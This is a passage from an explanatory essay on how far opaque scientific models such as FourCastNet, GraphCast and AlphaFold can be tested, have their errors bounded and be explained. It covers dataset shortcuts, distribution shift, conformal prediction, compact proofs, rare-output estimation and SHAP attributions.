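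Researchers can also search the data for shortcuts before they test any diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one suspect feature, such as the sharpness of the image. If the sharpness network can separate infected patients' images from the rest, sharpness is a shortcut in that dataset. The separation is measured by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. It doesn't require an explanation of any diagnostic model, but researchers have to suspect a feature before they can test for it.

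### Storms missing from the training data

Even a test without leaks or shortcuts measures a model's performance only on cases like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the ones people later use the model on. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such a shift for FourCastNet, an early machine-learning weather model.

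The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues removed from the 1979–2015 training data every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This took out roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data. As a control, they made a dataset of the same size that kept the strong storms. They also made two datasets that lacked strong storms in only one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of the five datasets, including the full one, and tested them on forecasting 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023.

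The networks trained without strong tropical storms could not forecast them. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the full and control networks fell below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5, while every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms stayed above 980. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

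On the usual scores, the same networks were about as accurate as the others for global weather, tropical weather and weaker storms, and they predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well. A weather service that checked only these scores would not have known that they would miss the most dangerous storms.

The networks that lacked strong storms in only one ocean did much better in that ocean. When FourCastNet was trained without strong western Pacific storms, it still did about as well as the full version on 3 of the 13 test storms there, so it had carried over something from strong storms elsewhere. Low pressure alone was not enough, because the networks that failed had been trained on many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures. Sun and colleagues think these storms didn't help because their physics is different. Heat from condensing water vapour drives tropical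 cyclones, while storms at higher latitudes draw on temperature contrasts between air masses.

Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to fail as FourCastNet did, because those models learn in the same way. But they tested only FourCastNet, partly because newer models take much more computing power to train.

### Forecasting records

Researchers have also tested newer models on weather that breaks local records, which is a less controlled test. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast and two other learned models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. They defined a record as a value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for the same place and calendar month. With each grid point and time counted separately, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind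 records.

The learned models mostly had smaller errors than the physics-based HRES on weather overall, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at nearly all lead times. The learned models predicted temperatures that were too low for record heat and too high for record cold, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke says that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

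Two studies from October 2026 object that this comparison was unfair. The learned models in it minimize squared error, so each forecast is an average over the possible outcomes, while HRES is a single simulation of one possible outcome. Even a perfect average will look too low on days that turn out to be extreme. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature $Y$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu = 38$ °C and standard deviation $\sigma = 2$. The best forecast by squared error is 38. On the days when the temperature passes some record $r$, its average is

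$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Y > r] = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}, \qquad a = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $a$ and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of $a$. If the record is 40 °C, the forecast of 38 is about 3 degrees too low on the days that break it. For a record of 42 °C, it is nearly 5 degrees too low. The error grows with the record even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

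Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the record. HRES still did better. But Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, re-ran the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and found that the temperature ranking depended on which dataset they treated as the truth. On temperature records, the learned models had smaller errors when measured against ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather they were trained on, while HRES had smaller errors against ECMWF's own operational analysis. HRES was more accurate on the observed wind records with either dataset, so the original result is more robust for wind than for temperature.

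A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. The share was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, which means that many of its misses occurred because its forecasts covered too narrow a range.

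The corrected ensemble still did worse than WeatherNext 2 and GenCast on the Brier score, which is the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of a record and $o$ is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it was not. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than that of the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, GenCast's was 21% better and the corrected ensemble's was 14% better.

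Wessel and colleagues also had to decide what counts as a record. ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases for 2022 and ECMWF's analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The learned models clearly did better when tested against the analysis, but the results against ERA5 were mixed. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations favoured the learned models, although by a smaller margin. Half of the station records still exceeded every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with about 62% for the physics-based one.

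Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles and examined where their gains came from. With ERA5 as the truth, all four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records two days ahead, and their lead on heat grew for thresholds further beyond the old record. But about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain at the heat record came from days when no record fell and it had given one a lower probability than the physics-based ensemble had. On days when heat records did fall, it was hardly better. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but it is a different skill from predicting a record. At the most extreme heat threshold, only 28 cases remained, too few to support a conclusion. The results for wind were mixed.

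Tropical cyclone forecasts show a similar split. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that WeatherNext 2 (research name FGN) predicted the location of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble did. But the peak winds it predicted were too weak, and the ensemble's were closer to the actual strength.

These results don't contradict the FourCastNet experiment, because a local record need not be new to the model. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than at any time in its 1979–2017 record. Every physics-based ensemble forecast made half a day ahead was too cool, while the learned ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the true one. But such temperatures are ordinary in summer in many hotter places, and the learned models had trained on data from the whole globe. Wessel and colleagues accept that learned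 models may still fail on weather unlike anything in their training data, but their study shows that the learned ensembles forecast heat in 2022 at least as well as the physics-based one.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The storm experiment worked because Sun and colleagues already suspected that strong storms would be a problem. When nobody has the right suspicion, an explanation can show testers where to look. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each of the patient's features.

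The team also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's own account, the team took the rule to the doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

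No held-out test on such data could have exposed the problem, because the prediction was correct. The held-out patients with asthma had received the same intensive care and survived just as often. The test measured the first of these probabilities, while a doctor deciding whom to admit needs the second:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home})$$

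A hospital that used patients' risk under usual care in place of their risk without it would send home some of its most endangered patients. Caruana (2022) notes that the same kind of model suits a health insurer, who wants to know what usually happens, but must be corrected before it is used to guide treatment. Hospitals can't easily collect the missing data, since it would be unethical to withhold care from people with asthma to see how many die.

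The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected that pattern, for example by retraining without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. If pregnant women had also received especially careful treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

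Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model that gave up little or no accuracy. It predicts the probability of death $p$ from a patient's features $x_1, \dots, x_{46}$:

$$g(p) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $g$ converts the probability into a risk score and $\beta_0$ is a starting value. Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows doctors how one feature raises or lowers the score. The last sum covers ten pairs of features, each shown as a coloured map. On data from 14,199 patients, the model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, a popular opaque method. The model contained the asthma pattern, which doctors could remove by setting one term to zero. It also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that faster or more aggressive care explains those patterns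 too.

Once someone suspects asthma, they can easily test an opaque network for the same fault by entering the same patient with and without asthma and checking whether the predicted risk falls. Testing all 46 features this way would be feasible, though they form 1,035 pairs, and an X-ray has far too many pixels for this approach. Someone would still have to decide which effects were suspicious. The readable rule explained the model and so showed the doctors where to look, but they needed their own knowledge of the phenomenon to see that intensive care was behind the pattern.

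### Does every test need an explanation?

Deutsch claims that this dependence on explanation is universal. He argues that a testable theory must at least explain why a particular experiment would test it, because it must explain which variables could confound the result. He concludes that "strictly explanationless predictions cannot exist".

The reasoning is that any two trials differ in countless ways, including the hospital, the treatment, the day of the week and the colour of the walls. A prediction without an explanation doesn't specify which of these matter, so if it fails, nobody can tell whether the prediction or the conditions were wrong. Testers also depend on background knowledge about their instruments. Deutsch recalls that when neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light, the only good explanation turned out to be a badly attached optical cable.

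The medical cases fit his claim well. The prediction "this patient is at low risk" is complete only with the condition "if she receives the usual care", and only a person who understands the treatment would think to add it. The record-breaking weather case fits too, because the rankings changed with the reference dataset. To judge which dataset was the better reference, Wessel and colleagues needed to know how the two differ, for instance in how finely they resolve mountains.

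Blind competitions are a harder case for Deutsch. AlphaFold came with no account of what might confound its predictions, yet the CASP competition tested it thoroughly. The explanation behind the test came from the experimenters, who knew how their instruments reveal the positions of atoms and how large the errors are, and from the organizers, who knew why the entrants couldn't have seen the answers. None of that knowledge concerns how AlphaFold computes a structure. Deutsch is right that a test needs an explanation, but the explanation can be about the test alone and doesn't have to come with the model.

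He also holds, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that passing a test never supports a theory, because tests can only expose problems. This would mean that a predictive model's years of good forecasts are no reason to expect a good one tomorrow. Most forecasters would reject that. If tomorrow's case resembles past ones in the relevant ways, the past error rate is a sensible estimate of the future one. But knowing which ways are relevant already requires some explanation, so he is partly right.

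To apply a test score to a new kind of case, users have to judge which differences will affect the model, and for an unexplained model they are largely guessing. CASP's proteins are ones that laboratories chose to study and managed to solve, so a high score there is a good reason to rely on AlphaFold for similar proteins. It is weak evidence about binding sites that an experimenter has deliberately destroyed, where the related co-folding models often left the ligand in place. Few people would have guessed that strong storms in another ocean would help FourCastNet and that deep low pressure outside the tropics would not. The alternative to guessing is to test the model on the new kind of case. For a storm stronger than any on record, the closest substitute is to leave the strongest known storms out of the training data and then test the model on them, as Sun and colleagues did.

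## Can the errors of an unexplained model be bounded?

A test score estimates a model's errors, but someone who relies on the model may also want a limit that the errors will not exceed. Statisticians can derive some limits from test results alone, without examining how the model works. They derive others from the model's parameters, and in those cases an explanation of the model can turn a worthless limit into a useful one.

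### Counting failures

The simplest bound comes from a run of tests without a failure. If a model fails on an unknown fraction $p$ of cases, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of $p$ that would make a perfect record less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

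If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails at most about 1% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rule works for any model, but low limits require many tests. A limit of one failure in a million requires about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test fails.

Jumper and colleagues tested AlphaFold on 3,144 recent protein chains. Even if it had predicted every one correctly, the test would only have established that its failure rate was below about one in a thousand. AlphaFold's public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, according to *Fold or flop*, so a failure rate of one in a thousand would mean about 200,000 bad ones.

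The rule assumes that the tests are independent draws from the same population as the cases the model will later be used on. It also assumes that the model stays unchanged. If the tester repairs it after a failure, she has a new model and must restart the count from zero.

### Conformal prediction

A predicted temperature is nearly always slightly wrong, so bounding the size of its error is more useful than counting failures. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed over several decades, provides such a bound. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as needing no assumptions about the model and minimal assumptions about the data.

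Suppose a modeller has a trained network $f$ that predicts temperature, and 99 cases with known temperatures that were not used to train it. She calculates the absolute error, $|y_i - f(x_i)|$, for each case. To get intervals that contain the true temperature 90% of the time, she takes the 90th smallest error, say 2.4 degrees, and reports $f(x)$ plus or minus 2.4 degrees for every new input $x$.

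To see why this works, add the error of the next case to the 99 known ones. If the new case does not differ systematically from the others, its error is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in that event it is no larger than the 90th of the original errors. In general, with $n$ calibration cases and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the modeller takes the $k$th smallest error, $q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and

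$$P\big(|y_{\text{new}} - f(x_{\text{new}})| \le q\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The argument does not depend on how $f$ works. Even a terrible model gets valid intervals, but they are too wide to be useful. The method also needs many calibration cases to bound rare failures. With 99 cases, the highest coverage it can target is 99%, and a miss rate of one in a million needs about a million cases.

The argument does need exchangeability, which means that the cases would be just as probable in any other order. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but a century of temperatures in a warming climate does not, because the later years tend to be warmer.

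The 90% is also an average over all cases. Imagine that the intervals contain the truth for 94% of ordinary weather, which makes up 95% of cases, but for only 14% of tropical cyclones, which make up the other 5%. Then

$$0.95 \times 0.94 + 0.05 \times 0.14 = 0.90$$

The guarantee holds, even though the intervals miss about six cyclones in seven. (It also averages over possible calibration sets. With one particular set of 99 cases, the true coverage will typically be a few percentage points above or below 90%.)

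A modeller can also get 90% coverage for cyclones by calibrating on them separately, but she has to think of doing so and have enough examples. She can't do this for every possible input. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input when the data may follow any continuous distribution. A continuous input almost never occurs twice, so there are no past errors for exactly that input, and without further assumptions the errors on similar inputs don't bound the error on it.

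The same introduction lists a version of the method for covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and outcomes as it was. The modeller gives each calibration case the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

which compares how common such inputs are now with how common they were. If patients over 70 made up 10% of the calibration cases but make up 40% at a new hospital, each of their errors counts four times, and everyone else's counts two thirds. The modeller then picks her cut-off from the weighted errors.

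This correction would not have worked for the chest X-ray networks, because the relation between their shortcuts and the diagnosis no longer held at new hospitals. Weighting also cannot help with a storm stronger than any in the calibration set, because the set contains no errors from such storms to weight more heavily. Even when the correction applies, the modeller usually has to estimate the weights, and any mistake in them weakens the guarantee.

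### AlphaFold's confidence in its own predictions

Some models estimate their own uncertainty, and unlike a single cut-off, the estimate can vary from case to case. AlphaFold gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score comes from a separate part of the network, which was trained to predict how well the distances between nearby atoms would match those in the experimental structure.

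People call a score like this well calibrated if the average accuracy at each level matches the score. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues checked pLDDT on 10,215 protein chains that AlphaFold had not trained on, with about 2.8 million amino acids. The best straight line through the results was

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.967 \times \text{pLDDT} + 1.9$$

Amino acids with a score of 90 therefore had an average accuracy of about 89, which is very good calibration, but individual amino acids scattered widely around the line. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues treat a score above 70 as a sign that the protein's backbone is generally right, and a score above 90 as a sign that most side chains also point the right way.

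Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, measured how far AlphaFold misplaced amino acids at each level of confidence:

| pLDDT | Median error (ångströms) | Share with an error over 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

For comparison, the position of a given amino acid typically differs by 0.3 ångströms between two crystals of the same protein that pack their molecules differently. The score separates good predictions from bad ones, but one in ten of the placements with the highest confidence scores is off by more than the width of a carbon atom.

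Some disagreements between a prediction and a published structure could come from errors in the published structure. To check, Terwilliger and colleagues calculated 102 density maps, which show where a crystal's electrons are, from X-ray data without using the published structures. In one protein, a stretch of six amino acids predicted with confidence scores above 90 lay almost entirely outside the density, while the published structure fitted it closely. Across all 102 proteins, at least 7% of the predicted side chains in regions with moderate to high confidence clearly conflicted with the maps, compared with 2% when the researchers tested one crystal's structure against another's data.

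pLDDT is also a local score. In regions with scores above 70, the distance between two atoms was typically wrong by 0.1 ångströms if they were close together and by 0.7 if they were about 50 ångströms apart. A protein can therefore consist of confidently predicted pieces in a distorted arrangement. (AlphaFold has a second score for the overall arrangement, which had a correlation of 0.84 with the truth on 151 long chains.) The score can be too cautious as well. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* describes low-scoring regions that look like normal protein, and at least some of these predictions appear to be mostly correct.

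The larger problem is that the confidence score comes from the same training as the prediction, so a distribution shift can make both wrong at once. AlphaFold 3 still placed many ligands in binding sites that Masters and colleagues had destroyed, often with confidence scores above 80.

A biologist could use conformal prediction to turn pLDDT into a proper bound. The table nearly provides one already, since 90% of amino acids with scores above 90 were within 2 ångströms. But amino acids in one protein tend to be wrong together, so she would have to treat each protein as a single case. The new protein would also have to be exchangeable with those in the calibration set, which probably isn't true of proteins that no laboratory has managed to crystallize.

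Some uses of a model don't require a bound on its errors. Crystallographers can use an AlphaFold prediction as a first guess when they interpret X-ray data, and the data then show whether the guess was good. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that these predictions worked for 208 of 215 structures on which the usual first guesses had probably failed.

### Limits built into the output

Engineers can also restrict what a model can predict, as ECMWF did with AIFS. If both the prediction and the true value must lie between $a$ and $b$, the error can't exceed $b - a$. This limit holds for every input, even after a distribution shift, and engineers can establish it without running a test or understanding the rest of the network.

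Physical limits do bound a model's error, but the bound is usually far too wide to be useful. A forecast of 0% relative humidity is within those limits even on a day when the humidity is 100%. Conservation laws are of limited help, because a forecast with the right total amount of water can still put the rain over the wrong country.

### Proofs about a particular network

A trained network is a fixed formula, so in principle one can prove things about its outputs over a whole range of inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) write in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that most research on neural network verification proves local robustness, meaning that no sufficiently small change to a given input can change the answer.

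One way to prove this is to start with a range for each input, calculate the resulting range for each unit in the first layer, and continue layer by layer. The ranges tend to grow too wide. Suppose an input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, two units both copy it, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0, but if we track only each unit's range, we lose the fact that the two units are always equal and can prove only that the output lies between −1 and 1.

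A robust model can still be inaccurate, because it can give the same wrong answer to every similar input. Gross and colleagues wanted to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. There are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, and running the network on every one of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. This proof requires no understanding of how the network works, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A fifth number would multiply the number of inputs by 64, and Gross and colleagues chose four because it was the longest sequence for which they could feasibly check every input.

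They then worked out how the networks solve the task. The attention a network gives a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, so the largest number gets most of it. The network then copies the number it attends to most. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Gross and colleagues used parts of this explanation to shorten the proof. They showed that if such a network is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. Checking the simple sequences took about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Proofs that used the whole explanation needed about 2 million operations, but the best of them proved a bound of only 70.2%.

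Shorter proofs give weaker bounds because a proof has to assume the worst about whatever it skips. Suppose that a network's margin of success is $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$, and that checking all combinations of $x$, $y$ and $z$ would take too long. One can find the minimum of each part separately:

$$\min_{x,y,z}\big[f(x,y)+g(y,z)\big] \;\ge\; \min_{x,y} f(x,y) + \min_{y,z} g(y,z)$$

This is valid but pessimistic, because the two minima may occur at different values of $y$, which could never happen together. If one knows that $g$ depends mostly on $y$ and hardly on $z$, one can move its average over $z$ into the first part:

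$$\min_{x,y}\big[f(x,y)+\bar g(y)\big] + \min_{y,z}\big[g(y,z)-\bar g(y)\big]$$

Now the second part is small, so assuming the worst about it weakens the bound only slightly. The explanation of the network showed where this trick would work, and the trick raised the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

A mistaken explanation can weaken the bound but can't make it false, because Gross and colleagues proved that each of their procedures gives a valid lower bound for any parameters a network of this design might have. In their own networks, they found some evidence that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds when the proofs are the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations.

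The main obstacle is what the explanation leaves out. In the network Gross and colleagues studied, attention depended on several matrices multiplied together. One simple pattern in the product was about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the product with that pattern added little error. But when they simplified each matrix separately, to save the work of multiplying them, the proof had to allow for the small leftovers reinforcing one another at every step. This made its limit on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The leftovers did not build up that way in the real network, but the researchers had no short argument to show it, and they suspect that often none exists in a form people could read. This network had a single layer, and a proof about a deep one would have to assume the worst case at far more steps.

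Scientific models pose a further difficulty, because a proof of accuracy needs a formal definition of the right answer. Such a definition exists for finding the largest of four numbers, but not for predicting the shape a protein has in a cell, so analyzing AlphaFold's parameters could not prove that its predictions match nature. The approach is better suited to a network used in place of known equations, which define the right answer, or to the formally specified systems described in some AI safety proposals.

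### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Gross and colleagues suggest studying a model's typical behavior instead of its worst case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has taken this approach. It wants to estimate how often a network produces a particular output by reasoning from the network's structure, and to do so more accurately than by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

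The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, which reports on its work in 2025, illustrates the idea with a failure that happens only if three conditions hold together. If each has a probability of one in a million, and the structure of the network shows that they are independent, the failure has a probability of

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Roughly three million runs are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities, whereas observing the failure itself would take about $10^{18}$. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability of failure would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate, so the evidence for independence would have to be extremely good.

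ARC is looking for an explanation that an algorithm can use, which may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The word "explanation" usually implies both a reason for the output and a person who understands that reason, but here no person has to understand it.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), tested methods that use less structure. The methods estimated how often a given token would be the top prediction of each of three small language models on random inputs. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running more than four billion inputs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

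One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs that favour the rare output and then corrects for the bias. If such an input is a thousand times as common in the biased sample as in the real distribution, each hit counts as a thousandth. The other approach extrapolates from the network's internal values on ordinary inputs. In one version, Wu and Hilton split each internal state into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part, so that $n$ runs gave $n^2$ artificial states. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. Neither requires knowing how the model works, but importance sampling depends on finding inputs that trigger the output. If the search misses them, the estimate will probably be far too low.

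ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates a network's average output without running the network. The paper studies one simple class of networks, plain layered ones with random weights and normally distributed random inputs. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the averages, variances and covariances of the values in the first layer. It also approximates their higher cumulants, which measure how far those values depart from a normal distribution. It uses these results to approximate the same quantities for the next layer, and so on to the output.

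For a network with $n$ units in each layer, sampling needs time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reduce the average squared error to $\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, if the depth is fixed and the required error is small enough. In tests on networks 256 units wide, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons are based on counts of arithmetic operations. ARC acknowledges that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

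The results for rare outputs are more relevant to bounds. With enough compute for 5,695 samples, ordinary sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. At probabilities a hundred times smaller, the algorithm's typical error was still under 30%.

This work concerns untrained networks, which do nothing useful. Random weights make the values inside a wide network nearly normally distributed, and the algorithm tracks only the simplest deviations from a normal distribution. Training can make certain complicated deviations important, and the algorithm would miss them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a rule for updating the estimate each time training changes the weights, which the center expects to be much harder.

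Progress on trained networks has so far been slow. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as test cases for attempts to explain a network completely. Hilton (2026) said in an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, that even on networks this small it can be surprisingly difficult to do as well as sampling without taking samples. GraphCast is far larger, with 36.7 million parameters. Its inputs are also real weather, which follows no formula that an algorithm could start from, and Wu and colleagues list such inputs as an open problem. Even if ARC solves these problems, its methods will still produce estimates. The 2026 theorem limits the average error over many random networks, so it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of an estimate for any particular network.

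### Which bounds need an explanation of the model?

A model's errors can be bounded without explaining the model, by counting failures, using conformal prediction, limiting the output, or constructing a proof that checks every input. For fairly common errors under conditions like those already tested, the bounds on an opaque model can be as good as those on a readable one.

We need an explanation of a model to bound its errors when failures are too rare to count or the inputs too numerous to check. A compact proof requires an explanation that captures nearly everything the network does. Estimating errors from a trained network's structure will probably require an explanation too, though perhaps not one that people can read. Nobody can yet supply such an explanation for a model the size of AlphaFold or GraphCast, so users of these models have no useful bound on very rare errors.

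Explaining the model would not remove the need for assumptions about the world. Conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, and a proof about average accuracy assumes a particular distribution of inputs. Whether next decade's storms will resemble the last decade's depends on the climate, so we could not determine it even from a complete account of how GraphCast computes its forecasts.

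## Can the explanations themselves be checked?

In Gross and colleagues' proofs, a mistaken explanation of the network could only weaken the bound. Most uses of explanations have no such safeguard. If a biologist reads that a network relied on a certain gene, the explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it is wrong about the network. It may also be right about the network and still mislead her about the cell.

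### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to one prediction. A popular method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. The method starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the actual values of the inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. The change can depend on the order, so an input's Shapley value is its average change over all $p!$ orders of the $p$ inputs:

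$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{p!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(S_{\pi}\cup\{j\}) - v(S_{\pi})\big]$$

Here $S_\pi$ is the set of inputs revealed before input $j$ in the order $\pi$. The value $v(S)$ is the average prediction when the inputs in $S$ keep their actual values and the others take values drawn from the data. The number of possible sets doubles with every extra input, so programs usually estimate the result from a sample.

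Suppose a biologist measures the activity of two genes, A and B, in thousands of cells, and in each cell the two activities are identical. She trains two models to predict how fast a cell grows. The first multiplies the activity of gene A by 2, and the second multiplies the activity of gene B by 2. The average activity is 3, so both models predict 6 on average. For a cell with an activity of 5, both predict 10.

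SHAP divides the difference of 4 between the two genes. In the first model, revealing gene A adds 4 whether it comes first or second, and revealing gene B adds nothing, so A gets 4 and B gets 0. In the second model, B gets 4 and A gets 0. Both attributions are perfectly faithful to their models, but neither shows which gene makes cells grow.

More data of the same kind would not help, because the two models would still make identical predictions. Infinitely many other models fit just as well, since $w x_A + (2-w)x_B$ gives the same predictions for any $w$. In his 2001 essay on the two cultures of statistics, Breiman called this multiplicity of good models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Real measurements rarely match exactly, but strongly correlated inputs cause nearly the same problem.

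The two models disagree only about cells in which one gene is active and the other is not. If the biologist silences gene A alone in the cell above, the first model predicts no growth and the second still predicts 10. She has to make such a cell to find out which is right.

A variant of SHAP draws the unrevealed inputs only from cells that match the revealed ones. Revealing either gene then also reveals the other, and each gets 2 in both models. These scores summarize the data fairly, but they give half the credit to a gene that the model ignores. The two genes can instead be scored as a group, which gets 4 in both models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) recommends scoring groups for a related reason. It proves that separate attributions can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs.

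### When attributions do no better than guessing

Many users of attributions want to know what a model would do if an input changed. A loan applicant might ask whether a higher credit score would help, and a radiologist might ask whether a watermark on the X-ray affects the model's diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a broad class of attribution methods cannot be relied on to answer such questions.

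The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a set of baseline cases $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a baseline to the case being explained.

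Suppose a model predicts crop yield from temperature alone. It predicts 5 tonnes per hectare at 20 °C and an average of 3 over the baseline cases. A complete method must give temperature an attribution of 2 whether the predicted yield rises or falls at 21 °C, so the attribution can't show whether warming would raise the predicted yield. Changing the model's predictions for 5 °C would also change the attribution at 20 °C, even if its predictions near 20 °C stayed the same.

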